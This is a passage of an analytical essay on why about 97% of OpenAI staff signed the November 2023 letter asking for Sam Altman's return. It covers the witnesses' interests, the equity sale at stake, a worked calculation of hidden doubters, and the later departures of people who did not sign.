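Each witness also had interests that could have affected their testimony. In 2025, Campbell and eleven other former employees asked the judge to hear their criticisms of OpenAI, in a brief accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). A critic of OpenAI has reason to say that she backed Altman only to avoid something worse. When Campbell testified, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, but withdrew the question after Musk's side objected (Field and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

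Sutskever had conflicting interests. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and that Musk's lawyers tried and failed to have the judge treat him as a hostile witness because of it. He said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He and Murati were also each running an AI company that competed with OpenAI. People with such different interests all said they had feared OpenAI would fall apart, which makes the fear more credible than any one person's account would.

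But they are three people out of about 750, and the lawyers did not choose them to represent the staff. Two had helped build the case against Altman before the firing, and the third worked on preparing for the dangers of advanced AI, so one would expect them to have more doubts about him than most. Their testimony proves that someone with serious reservations could sign, but the typical engineer or salesperson may not have shared those reservations. Neither side called a product engineer who had simply liked working for Altman, because neither needed one to argue about a charity's founding promises.

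The messages have the advantage that people wrote them during the crisis, without a jury in mind. But GeekWire noted that the documents released early in 2026 were a partial record, which Musk's side had picked to support his claims. His lawyers would have been glad to find a text in which Altman or Murati told someone to pressure a reluctant employee, so the lack of one in the published exhibits is modest evidence that the people at the top exchanged no such texts. It is much weaker evidence about what a team leader told an engineer over the phone on Sunday night, because a call like that would normally leave no text behind. Musk's lawyers also had little reason to look for evidence of such calls, since the case did not depend on how the staff had come to sign.

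## The money at stake and the pattern of who signed

Most of the people who signed stood to gain or lose money depending on what the board did next. OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), and on the weekend of the firing, employees were a few weeks away from a chance to sell some of them at a record price.

### What employees stood to lose

A PPU is a claim on profits that OpenAI might make in future. Sherwood News explains that employees get these units instead of the restricted stock and stock options that are usual at technology companies. The units aren't traded on an exchange. However much they were worth on paper, employees could turn them into cash only at a tender offer hosted by the company, in which investors buy units from employees at a set price. One such sale had already let some staff cash out, according to Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender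 as AI Talent War Heats Up*.

Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and a usual equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's summary of Business Insider's report. On those figures, more than 60% of a new employee's yearly pay came in equity that would be worth nothing if OpenAI failed. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* put key employees' equity at $10 million or more.

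The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the next sale. The first reports, including Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, put OpenAI's valuation in the deal at $80 billion or more, and the figure later settled at $86 billion. That was about three times the valuation at which investors had bought in the spring, which ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion* gives as $27–29 billion. Heeter and Clark reported in The Information that Thrive and other investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock. Split evenly among 770 people, that comes to $1.3 million each, though the real split would have been very uneven, and investors could sell too.

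When the board fired Altman, the sale was in its final stages and due to close as early as December. The investors had agreed to a price for a company with Altman in charge and its leading researchers in place. They had not yet paid, so they could still back out or ask for a discount. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to The Information.

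From then on, the sale's prospects depended on Altman's. By Saturday night it "appeared safe", because staff were working to bring him back. On Monday morning, with Altman apparently going to Microsoft, Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without him. The sale resumed once he returned and, after a delay, went through at $86 billion. Employees could see this connection without anyone explaining it to them.

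The unnamed employee who did not think Altman was the best chief executive told Business Insider, in a remark quoted by DailyAI, that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake." Someone who signs for that reason sincerely wants Altman back, though the signature would mislead anyone who read it as admiration. Casey Newton similarly wrote in Platformer that most of the staff preferred to work at a more traditional startup, partly because their equity in it would be worth millions.

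Shontell wrote on Monday that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but she named neither the firm nor her source. Murati later testified that staff had organized the petition. These accounts could both be true, since employees can organize a letter that an investor helped write. If Shontell was right, a firm with a great deal of money at risk helped choose the demands that staff had to accept or reject as a package.

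### Whether Microsoft would have made up the loss

A job at Microsoft would not by itself replace the units. On Tuesday, Kevin Scott publicly offered OpenAI employees a role that "matches your compensation", as quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*, but he did not say whether that covered units they already held.

Microsoft was more serious about hiring OpenAI's staff than most of them could have known. By Saturday evening it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary and prepared the papers to file on Monday. According to GeekWire's account of his deposition, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb OpenAI's team and match their pay and unvested equity. That is more than $30 million per employee, so the estimate either covered more than ordinary pay packages or included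 some enormous ones.

Unvested equity is equity an employee has not yet earned. The people hoping to sell in December would mostly have been selling units they had already earned, and GeekWire's account does not mention replacing those. One employee told Business Insider that Microsoft was unlikely to pay for the equity they would lose. SemiAnalysis guessed that Microsoft would swap key staff's units for its own stock, but that stock would vest over several years, so an employee about to put down a deposit on a house would still have had to wait.

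Fortune (2023) reported that Benioff's offer from Salesforce covered both cash and equity, and that he extended it to OpenAI employees on US visas whose jobs were in doubt. This mattered to them because they could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs. Few of OpenAI's researchers probably feared being out of work for long, but they stood to lose the windfall, and getting Altman back was the surest way to keep it.

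### Why each signature made the next one likelier

The trial witnesses signed because they feared that OpenAI would collapse. As the list of signatories grew, employees who cared only about their units had the same reason to worry. If the board refused to give in and 650 colleagues left, anyone who stayed would hold claims on the future profits of a company with about 120 people, and almost any outside offer would look better.

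This resembles a bank run, where depositors with no complaint about the bank join the queue once enough others have. Signing was easier than queuing because it committed nobody to leave. Each signature also made it a little more likely that the board would give way and the sale would go ahead. An employee who thought only about money therefore had good reason to sign at every stage, and more reason as the list grew.

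If money mattered a lot, people with more units should have signed sooner. No public record matches anyone's holdings to the time they signed, so nobody outside the company can check. The people who didn't sign provide a hint. Aschenbrenner later chose his freedom to speak over his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose name is missing from the fullest public copy of the letter, was also prepared to lose vested equity, according to the account thezvi reproduced. If money led most people to sign, we'd expect people like these not to. But there are only two of them, and both also had strong views about safety.

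### What staff did before the letter

Some employees backed Altman before the letter existed. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and two other senior researchers resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had announced its new team and before there was a large group of colleagues to follow. Their resignations are the weekend's best evidence of willing support, but only for those three people.

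On Saturday night employees posted messages of support for Altman and Brockman on X, many of them just a heart. SemiAnalysis wrote that most of the staff took part, but its name for the event, "the night of a hundred hearts", suggests fewer, since a hundred people would have been 13% of the company. A heart is easy to post, and colleagues can see who has posted one. Murati, who was then running the company, joined in, so an employee who stayed silent might have wondered whether anyone would notice.

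On Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return, and the board appointed Shear. Dozens of employees then announced internally that they were quitting, according to one person with knowledge of the situation cited in Efrati's *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return*. Telling your employer that you quit is a bigger step than posting a heart, though it is unclear how many gave formal notice before Altman came back two days later. They made their announcements in front of colleagues, so some may have felt carried along. But an employee who only wanted to avoid standing out had no need to resign, because most of the staff hadn't.

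The posts reading "OpenAI is nothing without its people" are weaker evidence. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) noted that Murati and several others posted the line early on Monday. By then, hundreds of people were signing the letter. Dozens of people don't independently write the same sentence, so each was copying colleagues or responding to a request. The sentence also doesn't mention Altman, so an employee who was angry with the board but indifferent to him could have posted it.

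Dozens of employees, and perhaps a few hundred, showed support for Altman in some way before many people had signed the letter. For the other signers, the signature is the main evidence that they supported him.

### How many doubters could 97% hide?

A simple calculation shows how much the count can tell us. This is an illustration, and the values of q in it are invented. Call anyone who wanted Altman back a supporter, whatever their reason, and everyone else a doubter. Suppose that every supporter signed, and that a share q of the doubters signed too. If s is the share of staff who were supporters, then the share who signed is s + (1 − s)q. Setting that equal to 0.97 and solving for s gives

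s = (0.97 − q) / (1 − q).

| Share of doubters who signed (q) | Doubters among 770 staff | Private support (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 46 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 115 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 230 | 70% |

Under these assumptions, all 23 people who did not sign were doubters. If half of all doubters signed, 23 of the signers were doubters. If nine in ten signed, 207 of the signers were.

We can't tell from the count alone which row is right, but the implied private support stays high until q gets close to 1. If only half the staff wanted Altman back, 94% of the doubters would have had to sign. Above that point, small increases in q lower the implied support sharply, to 40% when q is 95%.

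The assumption that every supporter signed is slightly wrong, since at least one was probably travelling and missed the chance, and correcting it raises the estimate of private support. If ten of the 23 non-signers were supporters who never got round to signing, private support would be about 83%, even if nine in ten doubters signed.

Nine in ten doubters might plausibly have signed, because if Altman came back, the few who hadn't would be known as employees who had declined to ask for him. The press had copies of the letter with the names on it, so anyone with a staff directory could work out who was missing, and the fewer they were, the more each one stood out. Signing carried hardly any risk, because if the board had won, it could not have punished 700 people for it.

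People do sign things they don't believe when refusing is dangerous enough. In communist Czechoslovakia, many people signed the Anticharter, a statement condemning dissidents, because they feared for their jobs. OpenAI's employees were in a much better position. A researcher who fell out with Altman could have found another very well-paid job within days, though not one that came with the December sale. Fear of being on the short list of people who hadn't signed could well have led half the doubters or more to sign, but it is harder to believe that it led 19 out of every 20 to do so.

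### The people who didn't sign

No full list of non-signers is public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* used the most complete copy of the letter it could find, which The New York Times had obtained. It has 702 names, leaving 68 of the 770 staff unlisted. But 747 people had signed by the end of Monday, so about 45 of those 68 signed within hours. Gizmodo could not find some former employees on the copy, including Leike, Aschenbrenner, Karpathy and Kokotajlo, but warned that some of them may also have signed later.

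A late signature is also weak evidence of reluctance. The shared document crashed under the load, and adding names became slow, so some people may have asked to sign hours before their names appeared.

The missing names seem to cluster among people who worked on safety, though those limits apply here too. A forum user checked one small group, the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on using a language model to explain what the parts of another model do. One had left OpenAI about eight weeks before the letter. Five of the other nine had signed when about 90% of the company had.

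If each of the nine had had a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others, five or fewer would have signed less than 1% of the time. But OpenAI had many teams and papers to choose from, and someone who checked a hundred groups of nine would expect to find about one with a rate that low by chance. Members of a team also talk to each other, so their decisions weren't independent. If two more of the nine had signed, the rate would have been 78%.

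Among the nine, who signed is also a bad guide to which side each person supported. The five signers include Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, and Leike is among the four who hadn't signed, though he had publicly called on the board to resign.

The group offers a rough check on the illustration above. If only five of its nine members signed, then at most 56% of the doubters among them did, because any supporters would have been more likely to sign. Applying 56% to the whole company, at the moment when 91% had signed, gives private support of at least 80%. I wouldn't put much weight on a figure from nine people, and a doubter surrounded by other doubters finds it easier to refuse than a lone doubter in the sales department. Still, people on at least one team were clearly able to refuse.

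### Why so many of them left

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted that many non-signers had left within months. If the company was freezing them out, he argued, many others had probably signed to protect themselves, which would make a claim of "95% approval" meaningless. He also gave a milder explanation, that people who disagreed with the company's direction felt unwelcome, or thought their work was doing harm, and decided to leave.

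According to a volunteer tally, at least 19 of the 68 people missing from the 702-name copy of the letter (28%) had left OpenAI by late September 2024, compared with at least 37 of the 702 who were on it (5%). Two of the 19 may have been contractors who could not have signed, but removing them only lowers the 28% to 25%.

Eleven of the 19 had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it. That team's members had their own reasons to leave. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI broke its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power, and Leike said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat". Kokotajlo wrote that he resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and that others left when they realized the company would not invest much more in safety. People with those worries would have been less likely to sign in November and more likely to quit by the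 following summer, even if nobody at OpenAI ever looked at the list.

Safety researchers who had signed the letter left too. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Four of the eight are on the 702-name copy of the letter. We would expect this if the dispute over safety drove people out, but a proper test would compare the share of signers on the team who left with the share of non-signers who did, and there is no public roster of the team.

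Disagreement over safety may not fully explain why non-signers left at a higher rate. Without the eleven, 8 of the remaining 57 left, or 14%, still well above the rate for signers. The eight include Karpathy and people who worked in policy, finance, recruiting and marketing. Eight departures are too few to show a pattern, and some of them may have been unhappy at OpenAI before November, but a quiet penalty for not signing would produce much the same numbers.

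Even if OpenAI punished some non-signers later, "meaningless" goes too far. Fear would have made doubters more likely to sign, so the count would be weaker evidence of private support, but it would still rule some things out. If half the staff had been doubters and one doubter in five had refused to sign, 77 names would have been missing on Monday night, but only 23 were.
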